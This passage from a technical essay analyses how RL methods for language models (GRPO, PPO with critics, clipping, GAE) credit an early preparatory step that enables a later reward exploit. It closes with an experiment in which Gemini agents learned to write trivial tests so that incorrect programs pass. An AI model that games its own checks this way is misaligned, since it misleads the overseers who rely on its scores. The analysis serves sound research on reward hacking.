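In the ten-decision task, the omission makes credit for the preparation depend on how the agent used to behave at decision 10. Suppose the batch comes from the starting policy, but the agent now exploits in half of its prepared episodes. In the old batch, preparing earns 0.9 on average and not preparing earns 1.0, so updates on this batch make preparation rarer even though it is now worth 1.3. The preparation's own ratio can't correct this, because it compares only how often the old and current policies prepare.

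This matters more the longer the system reuses a batch. In the earlier policy-gradient calculation with a step size of 0.1, the exploit rate took about 860 updates to double from 10% to 20%. Reusing samples for four updates, which is typical for GRPO, would hardly change the credit in that case.

Mao and colleagues derive a bound on the error from the missing product. A token's contribution to the bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens after it, so changes to early tokens matter most. Their method allows smaller changes to early tokens than to late ones and limits the total change accumulated so far. It improved scores on competition mathematics at every model size tested. It would presumably slow both the learning and the unlearning of a preparatory action near the start of a response.

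Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) show in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* that even when a late token's advantage is exact, its weight should include the ratios of all the tokens before it, because these determine how often the current policy would reach that point. In the ten-decision task, an exploit in an old episode should therefore count less if the agent now prepares less often.

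Using the whole product is impractical for responses that often exceed 10,000 tokens. If the ratios were independent with a variance of 0.001 each, their product over 10,000 tokens would have a variance of about 22,000. Lei and colleagues replace the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them. This gave more stable training and higher peak scores than the standard methods they tested, but the substitute is biased. The weight of everything after a preparation can fall if the preparation has become rarer, but can't rise if it has become more common.

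Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested much longer reuse in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, with 1,024 updates on each set of samples. Accuracy levelled off early under the usual limits on the ratio, while under much looser limits the model learned quickly and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to poor responses in which the current policy had made some token extremely unlikely. Removing those unlikely tokens from the update didn't help, but removing the ordinary tokens after them did. Those later tokens had normal ratios, so the token-by-token correction didn't reduce their weight, and the model kept training on continuations it would almost never reach.

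### What clipping does to rare early tokens

Clipping, which PPO introduced, is the usual way to limit the ratio. With the common range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with positive credit stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with negative credit stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

Limiting the probability ratio to a range lets a rare token's probability change very little in absolute terms. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio of 100 is far outside the range, although the probability has changed little. A common token's probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.80 and stay within the range.

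If the probability of preparing starts at 5%, clipping stops positive credit for preparing once the probability passes 6%. Reaching 45% would take about 12 batches if samples of preparing drove the whole increase and each batch stopped exactly at the limit. Starting from 0.1%, it would take about 34. Real updates can overshoot the limit, and negative credit for not preparing can raise the probability further. Clipping also slows the early decline, because negative credit for preparing stops once the probability falls below 4%.

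*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, describes this effect on words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The base model rarely produced these words, so their ratios rose quickly and clipping removed them after the first update on each batch. The developers instead limited the weight and kept the gradient, a method they call CISPO. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) compares limiting the weight in this way with clipping and with masking, which drops a whole response if its combined ratio falls outside the limits.

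For example, suppose a preparation has positive credit and has become three times as likely since the agent produced the sample.

| Treatment of the stale sample | Weight on the preparation's gradient |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1 |
| Token ratio without a limit | 3 |
| Clipping at 1.2 | 0 |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 |
| Masking the whole response | 0 if the response's combined ratio is outside the limits |

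Truncation would therefore let a batch keep reinforcing a rare preparation after clipping had stopped the updates. It doesn't help a preparation that has become less likely. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that, in successful responses, ratio weights give the least credit to tokens whose probability has fallen and the most to those whose probability has already risen, which can create a self-reinforcing loop. During the dip in the ten-decision task, this weighting would give the preparation less than its full credit for a successful exploit in an old episode.

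Keeping every gradient also has risks. CISPO, which does this, collapsed even with fresh data in tests by Lei and colleagues. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared corrections for staleness on a small model that learned school mathematics from samples up to 32 updates old. The two clipped methods matched the accuracy of training on fresh samples, while ignoring staleness or using unlimited ratios lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Clipping may therefore slow the learning of a rare token without visibly lowering average accuracy.

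Clipping affects few tokens overall. *Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with each batch divided among 16 updates, clipping removed about 1.8 tokens in 10,000 near the start of responses and 2.8 in 10,000 near the end, where the model was less certain of its next token. These are averages over all tokens at a given position, so a rare preparatory token near the start could still lose most of its updates.

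## How much credit reaches early tokens in critic-free training of language models?

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses full returns. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that critic-free policy gradients dominate the field, that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored, and that the discount is usually 1. Most critic-free methods score a whole response and give every token in it the same credit, however far the token is from the reward.

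### Scoring a group of responses

The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO's critic is typically about as large as the language model itself. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually comes only at the last token but the critic has to be accurate at every token. GRPO uses the average score of several responses in place of the critic's estimate:

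1. The model writes a group of G responses to the same prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each response i a score rᵢ.
3. The algorithm standardises the scores: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Every token in response i receives the advantage Aᵢ.
5. A clipped policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

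*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each response with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average score of the other G − 1 responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the gradient estimate is exactly unbiased because a response's own score doesn't enter its baseline. GRPO's group mean does include the response's own score, but Murphy shows that this only multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G. The important difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out.

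*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives GRPO from REINFORCE. When the only reward comes at the end of a response, the reward-to-go is the same at every token. GRPO therefore corresponds to λ = 1 with no discount, and the first of 30,000 tokens gets as much credit as the last.

The original version also divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. If preparing for an exploit makes responses longer, this division weakens the credit for all their tokens equally. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each reasoning step. In that version, a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores of its own step and all later ones, again without decay.

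### A group of sixteen

Suppose each decision in the ten-decision task is one token, and the starting policy produces a group of 16 episodes. An episode scores 1 without preparation, 0.8 with preparation and an honest finish, and 1.8 with preparation and the exploit. If one episode exploits and the other 15 don't prepare, then

mean = (15 × 1 + 1.8)/16 = 1.05

standard deviation = √[(0.75² + 15 × 0.05²)/16] = 0.194

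Every token in the exploiting episode gets 0.75/0.194 = +3.87, and every token in the others gets −0.05/0.194 = −0.26.

If the one episode that prepares the exploit finishes honestly instead, the mean reward is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is 0.0484. Each token in that episode gets an advantage of −0.1875/0.0484 = −3.87, and each token in the other episodes gets +0.26.

The two results have the same size, although the exploit gained 0.8 and the failed preparation lost only 0.2. When one score differs from 15 identical ones by d, it differs from the mean by 15d/16, and the standard deviation is |d|√15/16. The ratio is therefore √15 if d is positive and −√15 if d is negative, whatever its size. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the variance gives 3.75 instead of 3.87.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes the same effect in groups of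 two, where standardising keeps only the sign of the difference.

| Contents of the group | Share of groups | Exploiting episode | Prepared, honest finish | No preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation at all | 44% | – | – | 0 |
| One prepared, honest finish | 33% | – | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| One exploit | 3.7% | +3.87 | – | −0.26 |
| One exploit and one prepared, honest finish | 2.6% | +3.76 | −1.17 | −0.18 |

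The model learns nothing from the 44% of groups without any preparation, because all the scores within each group are equal. Most of the remaining groups contain several prepared episodes and no exploit. About 8% of all groups (1 − 0.995¹⁶) contain a completed exploit.

### The threshold for encouraging preparation

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the net push towards preparing is the sum of the advantages of the prepared episodes. While preparation is rare, a group seldom has more than one. That episode gets +3.87 with probability q and −3.87 with probability 1 − q, for an average of

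3.87q − 3.87(1 − q) = 3.87(2q − 1)

This is positive only when q exceeds 0.5. With leave-one-out baselines and no division, the same episode gets +0.8 or −0.2, for an average of

0.8q − 0.2(1 − q) = q − 0.2

The threshold is then 0.2, as with exact gradients. Dr. GRPO has the same threshold, since its advantages are 15/16 as large.

Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the average over groups, though within one group it can't change whether preparing gains or loses, because it scales all the advantages equally. It multiplies the loss from a lone failed preparation by about 21 but the gain from a lone exploit by only about 5. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a similar bias when models predicted uncertain outcomes. The division made their predictions overconfident, but they stayed calibrated without it.

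Groups with several prepared episodes reduce the distortion. At the starting preparation rate of 5%, including them lowers the threshold to about 0.44. As preparation becomes rarer, the threshold moves back towards 0.5.

The higher threshold makes the early decline much deeper. A lone exploit and a lone failure now count equally, as they would under the larger penalty of 0.5 considered earlier. If we account for groups with several prepared episodes, preparation falls to roughly 0.2% before recovering, compared with 3.5% under the plain gradient. At 0.2%, only about 3% of groups contain any preparation, so a real training run might never reach the recovery.

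With other rewards, standardising can favour the hack. Suppose a failed preparation scores 0.8 below honest work and a completed exploit scores 0.2 above it. Preparing then raises the expected reward only when q exceeds 0.8, but GRPO begins to encourage it at about 0.5. If preparing doesn't lower the reward, which is plausible when a test only passes or fails the final result, a failed preparation scores the same as honest work. Nothing then discourages preparation, and a single exploit reinforces it however small q is.

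Pass-or-fail scores also give extra weight to exploits on very hard tasks. Suppose honest attempts at a task always fail and one exploit in a group of 16 passes. The standard deviation of the group's scores is 0.242, and dividing by it makes the exploit's advantage about four times as large. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates a factor of nearly 3 for groups of 8 and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

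According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with very large groups maximises 2 arcsin √s, where s is the pass rate, while Dr. GRPO maximises s itself. Under GRPO, a small rise in the pass rate therefore counts about five times as much at 1% as at 50%.

Small groups add another bias if training uses only groups with mixed results. If the true pass rate is 1%, any mixed group of 16 has a mean of at least 6%, so its baseline is too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that standardising rescales this kind of error but doesn't remove it.

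### How shared tokens cancel

Tokens given the same advantage can still change probability in opposite directions. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured each token's probability just before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half of the tokens became less likely when their response's advantage was positive, or more likely when it was negative. The share of tokens that became more likely was similar in successful and failed responses. This pattern largely disappeared when the update used only successful responses.

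They explain this with a first-order approximation. Let gⱼ be the gradient of token j's log-probability, η the step size and N the number of tokens in the batch. One update changes that log-probability by about

(η/N) [Aⱼ |gⱼ|² + Σₖ Aₖ (gⱼ · gₖ)]

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The first term comes from the token's own advantage and the rest from its interactions with other tokens. Looking only at the model's output layer, Cheng and colleagues find that strong interactions occur mainly between two copies of the same token that the model considered unlikely in both places. For two copies with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the interaction is proportional to (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂). This factor is 0.90 if both probabilities are 5% and 0.0001 if both are 99%.

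They tested this by leaving selected tokens out of an update. In about 75% of cases, leaving out unlikely copies of the token under study made that token less likely than it would have been after the full update. Leaving out random tokens had this effect in about 50% of cases.

The cancellation hypothesis follows from this. Tokens that occur in both successful and failed responses receive opposing pushes, which cancel, while tokens found mainly in successful responses are reinforced. If mᵢ measures how strongly response i contains some feature, the net push on that feature is

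Σᵢ Aᵢ mᵢ = Σᵢ Aᵢ (mᵢ − average m)

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the positive and negative credit for a routine decision that occurs in every episode cancel out. In the group of 16 with one exploit, such a decision receives 3.87 − 15 × 0.26, which is zero apart from rounding. Preparation occurs only in the exploiting episode, so it keeps the full +3.87. REINFORCE needed many episodes to cancel the credit for routine decisions, but a group can cancel much of it in one update.

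A preparatory step found mainly in exploiting responses should therefore be reinforced strongly, even if it comes thousands of tokens before the exploit. The same is true of any accidental feature of those responses, such as an unusual phrase, until it appears in other groups without higher reward. If honest responses often contain the preparatory step too, much of its credit cancels. In the example, if four of the honest episodes had also prepared, preparing would receive no net credit. An ordinary step such as opening a configuration file could therefore be essential to an exploit and still receive little net credit.

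Cheng and colleagues tested whether the surviving credit goes to useful tokens by sampling 256 continuations with a given token fixed and 256 from the point just before it. Tokens that training had made more likely raised the success rate more than tokens it had made less likely, in both successful and failed responses. The difference grew with the number of responses per prompt, but it shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all responses failed or nearly all succeeded. If an exploit is the only way to pass, nearly all responses fail when it first appears, so credit for the tokens that prepared it may be least reliable then.

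Cancellation also requires the responses in a group to enter the same update. Training software often splits them at random between several updates. Keeping each prompt's responses together and balancing successes with failures raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.7 points. The reward in these tests was for correct answers. The output-layer approximation predicted the direction of a token's change only about 70% of the time, so the account may miss some interactions.

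### Traces without a critic

*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) adds eligibility traces to GRPO. An ordinary trace passes each TD error back to earlier tokens with decaying weight. Since GRPO has no critic to supply TD errors, GRPO-λ replaces each one with the response's group advantage. Setting λ to 0 then gives ordinary GRPO.

This changes what λ does. TD errors along a response add up to its return minus the starting estimate, so a real trace spreads one total over time. GRPO-λ instead repeats the whole advantage A at every token. Without a discount, a token with n tokens left, including itself, receives

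A (1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = A (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

In the ten-decision task with λ = 0.99, decision 1 gets 9.6 times as much credit as decision 10. In a long response, early tokens would get nearly 100 times as much as the last token. GRPO-λ strengthens early credit under this formula, before any clipping, whereas lowering λ from 1 in PPO weakens it.

Parthasarathi and colleagues also raise every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, because strongly negative ones destabilised training. In the ten-decision task, a lone exploit would still count +3.87 but a lone failed preparation only −0.1. While preparation is very rare, the threshold for encouraging it falls from 0.5 to

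0.1/(3.87 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

The starting policy exploits in 10% of prepared episodes, so preparation would increase from the start of training. The limit on negative advantages would help this hack much more than the traces would, because the traces scale gains and losses at decision 1 equally.

GRPO-λ improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all four models tested. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.9% to 45.1%. The models also moved further from their starting point than under GRPO, and training was less stable. The gains may come partly from the limit on negative advantages. In one set-up with separate rewards for format and accuracy, a model eventually learned to pursue the easier reward, so Parthasarathi and colleagues trained on accuracy alone.

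One reason given for adding traces is that the group mean estimates value only at the start of a response, so it is less accurate for later tokens. With a leave-one-out baseline, this inaccuracy adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it.

### Measuring value partway through a response

A more direct way to separate useful steps from useless ones is to stop partway through a response, sample several continuations and average their scores. VinePPO does this at every reasoning step, which takes a lot of compute. *ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does it at only a few points, where the model is uncertain about its next tokens.

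ProbePO pulls each measured value towards the group mean to reduce noise. It then credits the tokens between neighbouring points with the change in value between those points. Finally, it shifts these credits so that their average over the response equals the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Suppose ProbePO measures the value just after decision 1 in the lone exploiting episode. Under the starting policy, continuations from there have an average total score of 0.9. With eight continuations and a pull equivalent to four extra samples at the group mean of 1.05, the estimate is

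(8 × 0.9 + 4 × 1.05)/12 = 0.95

The value falls by 0.10 at the preparation and rises by 0.85 over the remaining nine decisions. Dividing these changes by 0.194 and applying the shift at full strength gives −0.54 for the preparation and +4.36 for each later decision. GRPO would have given all ten decisions +3.87.

ProbePO discourages the preparation even in the episode where the exploit worked, because under the current policy preparing usually doesn't lead to a higher reward. If the agent exploited in 90% of prepared episodes, the preparation would get a credit of +4.42 and the later decisions +3.81. At that rate, the preparation would also get positive credit in an episode that finished honestly, as it did with an accurate critic and one-step TD.

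ProbePO beat GRPO on all six mathematics benchmarks for each of three models, with average gains of 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. On one model, it averaged 19.3% against VinePPO's 17.3% and took 76% less time to train. In a separate test, choosing measurement points at random lowered the average by 1.3 points. However, the model's uncertainty is only a rough guide to how much the next token affects the expected reward (the correlation is about 0.27). A preparatory action to which the model assigns very little probability could easily go unmeasured.

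### Agents with many turns

Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. GRPO assigns the same advantage to a decisive tool call and a trivial formatting step.

The credit for an early preparation doesn't fade with the number of turns. If each decision had its own logits, irrelevant turns with no reward of their own wouldn't make it noisier either. But in a neural network, all tokens share the same weights, so updates for the other tokens can obscure the preparation's effect. Zhang cautions that no general rule relates this noise to the number of turns, but describes experiments in which agents trained on a single final reward fell into repetitive behaviour.

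Measuring value partway through an agent's task is harder than partway through a math problem, because it requires restoring the environment as well as the text. If the preparation changed a file permission, continuations run from the transcript in a fresh environment would lack that change, and the exploit would fail in all of them.

Some methods avoid running the environment again by using a language model to estimate what would have happened otherwise. C3, one of the methods Zhang describes, replaces a turn with a default action and has a model estimate the new outcome. In the ten-decision task, if the model correctly predicts that the exploit would have been impossible without the preparation, the preparation gets 1.8 − 1.0 = +0.8. If the model predicts that the exploit would have worked anyway, the preparation gets 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2. Zhang proves that when relevant parts of the environment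 are hidden, the transcript, actions and rewards may not determine even the sign of an action's causal effect. GRPO doesn't face this problem, since it compares the scores of complete attempts, but it needs enough attempts both with and without the preparation.

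## Do learned critics credit early tokens better in language models?

A learned critic can estimate value at every token without sampling extra continuations. PPO, the usual method for training a language model with a critic, combines the critic's TD errors using generalised advantage estimation, traditionally with λ = 0.95 and no discount. With these settings, the TD error containing the final reward has a weight of about 0.006 in the advantage estimate for a token 100 steps earlier, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for a token 1,000 steps earlier. About 95% of the total weight is on TD errors from the next 60 tokens, so an early token's credit depends almost entirely on whether the critic's estimate changes soon after it.

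### Baseline or bootstrap target

PPO uses λ to compute both the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets, and the two λ values can differ. The policy's λ determines how much the advantages rely on the critic.

If the policy's λ is 1, the critic is only a baseline. A poor critic adds noise but no bias, and all credit still comes from the response's own reward, as in GRPO. If λ is below 1, the critic's estimates at later tokens also serve as bootstrap targets. This can credit preparation in a response that never exploits, but it can also pass the critic's errors on to the policy.

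If the critic's λ is below 1, the reward reaches early estimates in stages. By the earlier coin argument, a tabular critic with a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.95 would need about 510 passes to carry half the reward back to an estimate 1,000 tokens earlier, compared with 7 passes if λ = 1.

### Two repairs to PPO

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied why PPO fails on mathematics problems that require long responses in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and scores fell. They attribute this partly to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model is trained to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores, so the critic's estimates rise along the response even when nothing has improved. The resulting positive TD errors add up most at early tokens, and the policy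 learns to favour those tokens and stop sooner. The other cause they identify is that the final reward decays in the critic's targets.

Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on full returns from a fixed policy. During the main training, it keeps the critic's λ at 1 and sets the policy's λ separately. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and made the policy's λ depend on the response length l:

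λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

For a response of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998. Both papers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| AIME score (%) | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-adaptive λ | – | 45 |
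| Critic-free comparison | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO, a refinement of GRPO) |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

Critic pretraining clearly matters. The evidence for separate λ values is harder to interpret, because the VC-PPO run without them has the same AIME score as a run with λ = 1 for both critic and policy. If these are the same run, the comparison shows how much the score drops without bootstrapping in the policy, but does not test the effect of decay in the critic's targets. Runs with policy λ values of 0.95 and 0.99 both scored above 41. VAPO's lead over DAPO also has causes other than the critic, since VAPO's score fell to 54 without an extra loss that imitates correct answers.

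### What a preparation would receive

VAPO adapts λ to response length, but the first token of a long response still gets almost no direct credit from the final reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward's weight at that token approaches e^(−1/α), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for α = 0.05.

Suppose an agent in the ten-decision task always exploits once it has prepared, but 10,000 tokens now separate the two steps. A prepared state is worth 1 more than an unprepared one. Let d be the share of this difference that the critic detects immediately after the preparation, and w the weight with which the final reward reaches it. If the critic detects the rest only at the exploit, the average credit for preparing exceeds that for not preparing by

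−0.2 + d + w(1 − d)

| Policy setting | w | Critic detects nothing (d = 0) | Critic detects half (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | effectively 0 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 1.5 | 0.51 | +0.31 | +0.56 |
| λ = 1 (critic as baseline) | 1 | +0.80 | +0.80 |

In the first two rows, the agent learns to prepare only if the critic detects at least a fifth of the difference. When the critic is used as a baseline, whether it detects the preparation affects only the noise.

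### How accurate are critics partway through a response?

*VinePPO* (2024) compared the estimates of PPO's critic with the average score of 256 continuations from each reasoning step. For most of training, the critic was close to chance at identifying the best next step. Its errors were smaller at early steps than at late ones. The paper attributes this to memorisation, because early steps resemble those in the training data. An early step that prepares a rare exploit would be unfamiliar, so memorisation would probably not help the critic value it.

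*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO critics at about 5,000 intermediate points in solutions to mathematics problems. On problems the critic hadn't trained on, its average error was 0.161 with λ = 1 and 0.169 with λ = 0.95. Using the average reward of the group of responses as the estimate at every point gave an error of 0.164. Even when the critic had trained on the same problems, its error fell only to 0.152, and its estimates stayed very close to the group average. A critic that gives the group average throughout a response would have a d of zero.

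Their two alternatives, Numca and Hista, estimate values without training a critic. Numca pools responses to the same problem that have produced the same numbers so far. Hista compares the model's internal representations and averages the rewards of the most similar partial responses. On general mathematics, Hista had an error of 0.145, against 0.187 for PPO's critic and 0.208 for the group average. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average benchmark scores by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. Both methods use their estimates as baselines. Numca would miss a preparatory action that produced no new number, and Hista might average together similar responses that differ in a single early action.

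Making critics larger may not help much. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (*Bringing Value Models Back*, 2026) trained conventional critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of one fixed policy, and the errors were similar at every size. They argue that a single pass through a network of fixed depth can't compute some value functions, however large the network. Their critic, GenAC, writes out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. To test whether critics can separate good steps from bad ones, they sampled several possible next segments from the same point and checked how often the segment each critic scored highest was the best.

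| Candidate segments | Chance | Conventional critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

GenAC is better, but it is still usually wrong with eight candidates. Training with GenAC gave an average of 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. It used about 2.1 times as much compute per iteration as PPO.

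Shan and colleagues also found that GPT-5, when prompted to estimate values, was much less accurate than their trained 8-billion-parameter critic. They explain that a value depends on what a particular policy will do next, so knowing that an exploit exists would not be enough to estimate the value of a state where it has been prepared.

### Critics with extra information

*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic information that the policy lacks, such as a reference answer or the other responses in the group with their rewards. In the main experiments, λ is 1 for both critic and policy, so this information can affect learning only by reducing variance. The informed critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary one in all four comparisons. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the informed critic received the solved grid and the ordinary critic did worse than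 a simple group average.

Seeing a reference answer helps a critic judge honest progress but may not help it recognise preparation for an exploit. If the critic's estimates for prepared states are too low, they could bias the policy against preparing when bootstrapping is used, but would not when the critic is only a baseline. Information about the environment's hidden state, such as a changed file permission, could instead make preparation much easier for the critic to detect.

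In a separate test, Venkatraman and colleagues lowered the policy's λ to about 0.99989, so the final reward still had 40% of its full weight at the first of 8,192 tokens. This improved rewards with both kinds of critic. Several earlier studies compared λ = 1 with values so low that the final reward had almost no weight at the start of their responses, so they could easily have missed the range where a little bootstrapping helps.

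### Which systems bootstrap?

Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, write that recent methods use critics only as baselines. This is true of *LE CRITIQUE*'s main experiments, but VC-PPO and VAPO use the critic's values to bootstrap when they update the policy, though they train the critic itself on full returns.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agents that act over many turns. Its method, SAO, computes advantages across turns, skips text from the environment, and uses α = 1.5, the third row of the table above. It needs only one response per prompt, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8%, against 27.0% for GRPO with the same limits on stale tokens. The developers of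 GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training.

*Trust the Critic More* bootstraps the critic's targets as well. Its method, AC2, starts from a partial response, samples several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and scores each one by the critic's estimate at its end. Each continuation's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and that average also becomes the critic's new target for the partial response. AC2 does this only on problems where the critic has recently been accurate and the policy has succeeded at least once, and runs every continuation to the end on other problems. On olympiad proofs, AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and peaked at 20.6%.

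AC2 could therefore reinforce a preparation before any continuation reached the exploit. Suppose the agent exploits in 90% of prepared episodes, the critic is exact, and one of 16 continuations contains the preparation. The critic scores that one 1.7 and the others 1.0, so the preparation gets a credit of +0.66. The accuracy check would give little protection against a wrong estimate here, because a rare preparation hardly affects the average error on a problem. AC2 also gives the critic an earlier successful response as a reference, which would be an example of the hack if that response succeeded by exploiting the reward.

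*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bootstraps from turn to turn. Its critic estimates one value per turn, with both λ and the discount at 0.95, and separate token values that only redistribute credit within a turn. The most relevant test is Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable many moves later. With a reward only for success, VETTA solved 84.9% of levels and a simpler turn-level critic 78.1%, while a token-level critic solved 35.4% and GRPO 28.7%. But Hou and colleagues found that token-level values beat turn-level ones on mathematics with tools, so the best unit seems to depend on the task.

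Two other methods bootstrap without a learned critic. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) merges identical observations from different attempts into one state and repeatedly updates each state's value from the states that followed it. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also passes value back to a state from attempts that never visited it, which is a form of stitching. If one attempt prepared the exploit and used it, and another prepared it but finished honestly, merging their prepared states would value both preparations at 1.3, ignoring discounts. But if the observation doesn't reveal the preparation, merging would mix prepared and unprepared attempts, and the result would be the same as with the critic that couldn't detect the preparation.

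### With or without a critic

Critics take extra memory and computation, and a policy trained on their bootstrapped values inherits their errors. Supporters attribute these errors to how people train critics. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) matched or exceeded group-based methods with a single response per prompt. It trained its critics on full returns and used a length-adaptive λ, but its comparisons don't account for the critic's extra memory and computation.

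Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when each approach is better. They measure how closely a batch's gradient points in the true direction. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the two is approximately

c/√(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures noise and c is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise c, which bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers. If a critic-based method had c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a critic-free one c = 1 and ν = 1,000, the critic would help for batches below 1,500 and hurt above that.

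The experiments broadly followed this pattern, with PPO generally ahead at small batch sizes. On mathematics, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO (α = 0.1) at batches of 1,024 responses and matched lightly bootstrapped PPO (α = 1.5) at 256. For agents working in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest batch tested, and each setting had only one training run. When their scores were level, GRPO needed less computation.

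Sampling long agent tasks takes a lot of compute, which favours small batches and therefore critics. But when the preparation is rare, a larger batch gives GRPO more prepared responses to compare, while it doesn't correct a policy update that bootstraps from a critic that can't tell prepared text from unprepared text.

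## What happens when agents are trained where an early step enables an exploit?

Most of the critics discussed so far learned from tasks with correct rewards. Farquhar and colleagues used a policy-gradient method to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, on two tasks with flawed rewards. In each task, the model gave two responses, and the first could make a higher score possible for the second.

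### Writing tests for one's own code

In the first task, the agent receives a short programming problem. In step 1 it writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. In step 2 it sees the problem and its own tests, and writes a program. A fixed copy of the original model scores the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they are valid and correct, but ignores how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of these tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

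The agent can write ten very easy tests in step 1 without losing reward, because an easy test can still be correct. In step 2, a program that doesn't solve the problem can pass all of them. Writing the easy tests is the preparatory action, and submitting that program is the exploit.

The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reference tests that did not affect the reward. Gemini could already solve such problems well, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. They believe this also affected exploration in subtle ways. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that trained step 1 only on the test score, and ran each with ten random seeds.

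After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better programs, but the ordinary agents already tended to write narrower tests. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agents were hacking strongly, writing trivial tests and incorrect programs that passed them. They earned more training reward than the other agents but did badly on the reference tests. The other agents did better on the reference tests and kept improving throughout.

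Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so exploration doesn't explain the difference. The rewards were also the same. But only the ordinary agents' step 1 learned from the program's score, which is direct evidence that credit from the later step taught those agents to prepare for the hack.

The experiment doesn't show how that credit reached the earlier step. The training used a second language model as a critic to estimate values, but the rest of the procedure is proprietary, so the credit could have come from full returns, from the critic or from both. Estimating values would have been unusually easy for a critic here, because the prompt for step 2 contains the tests.

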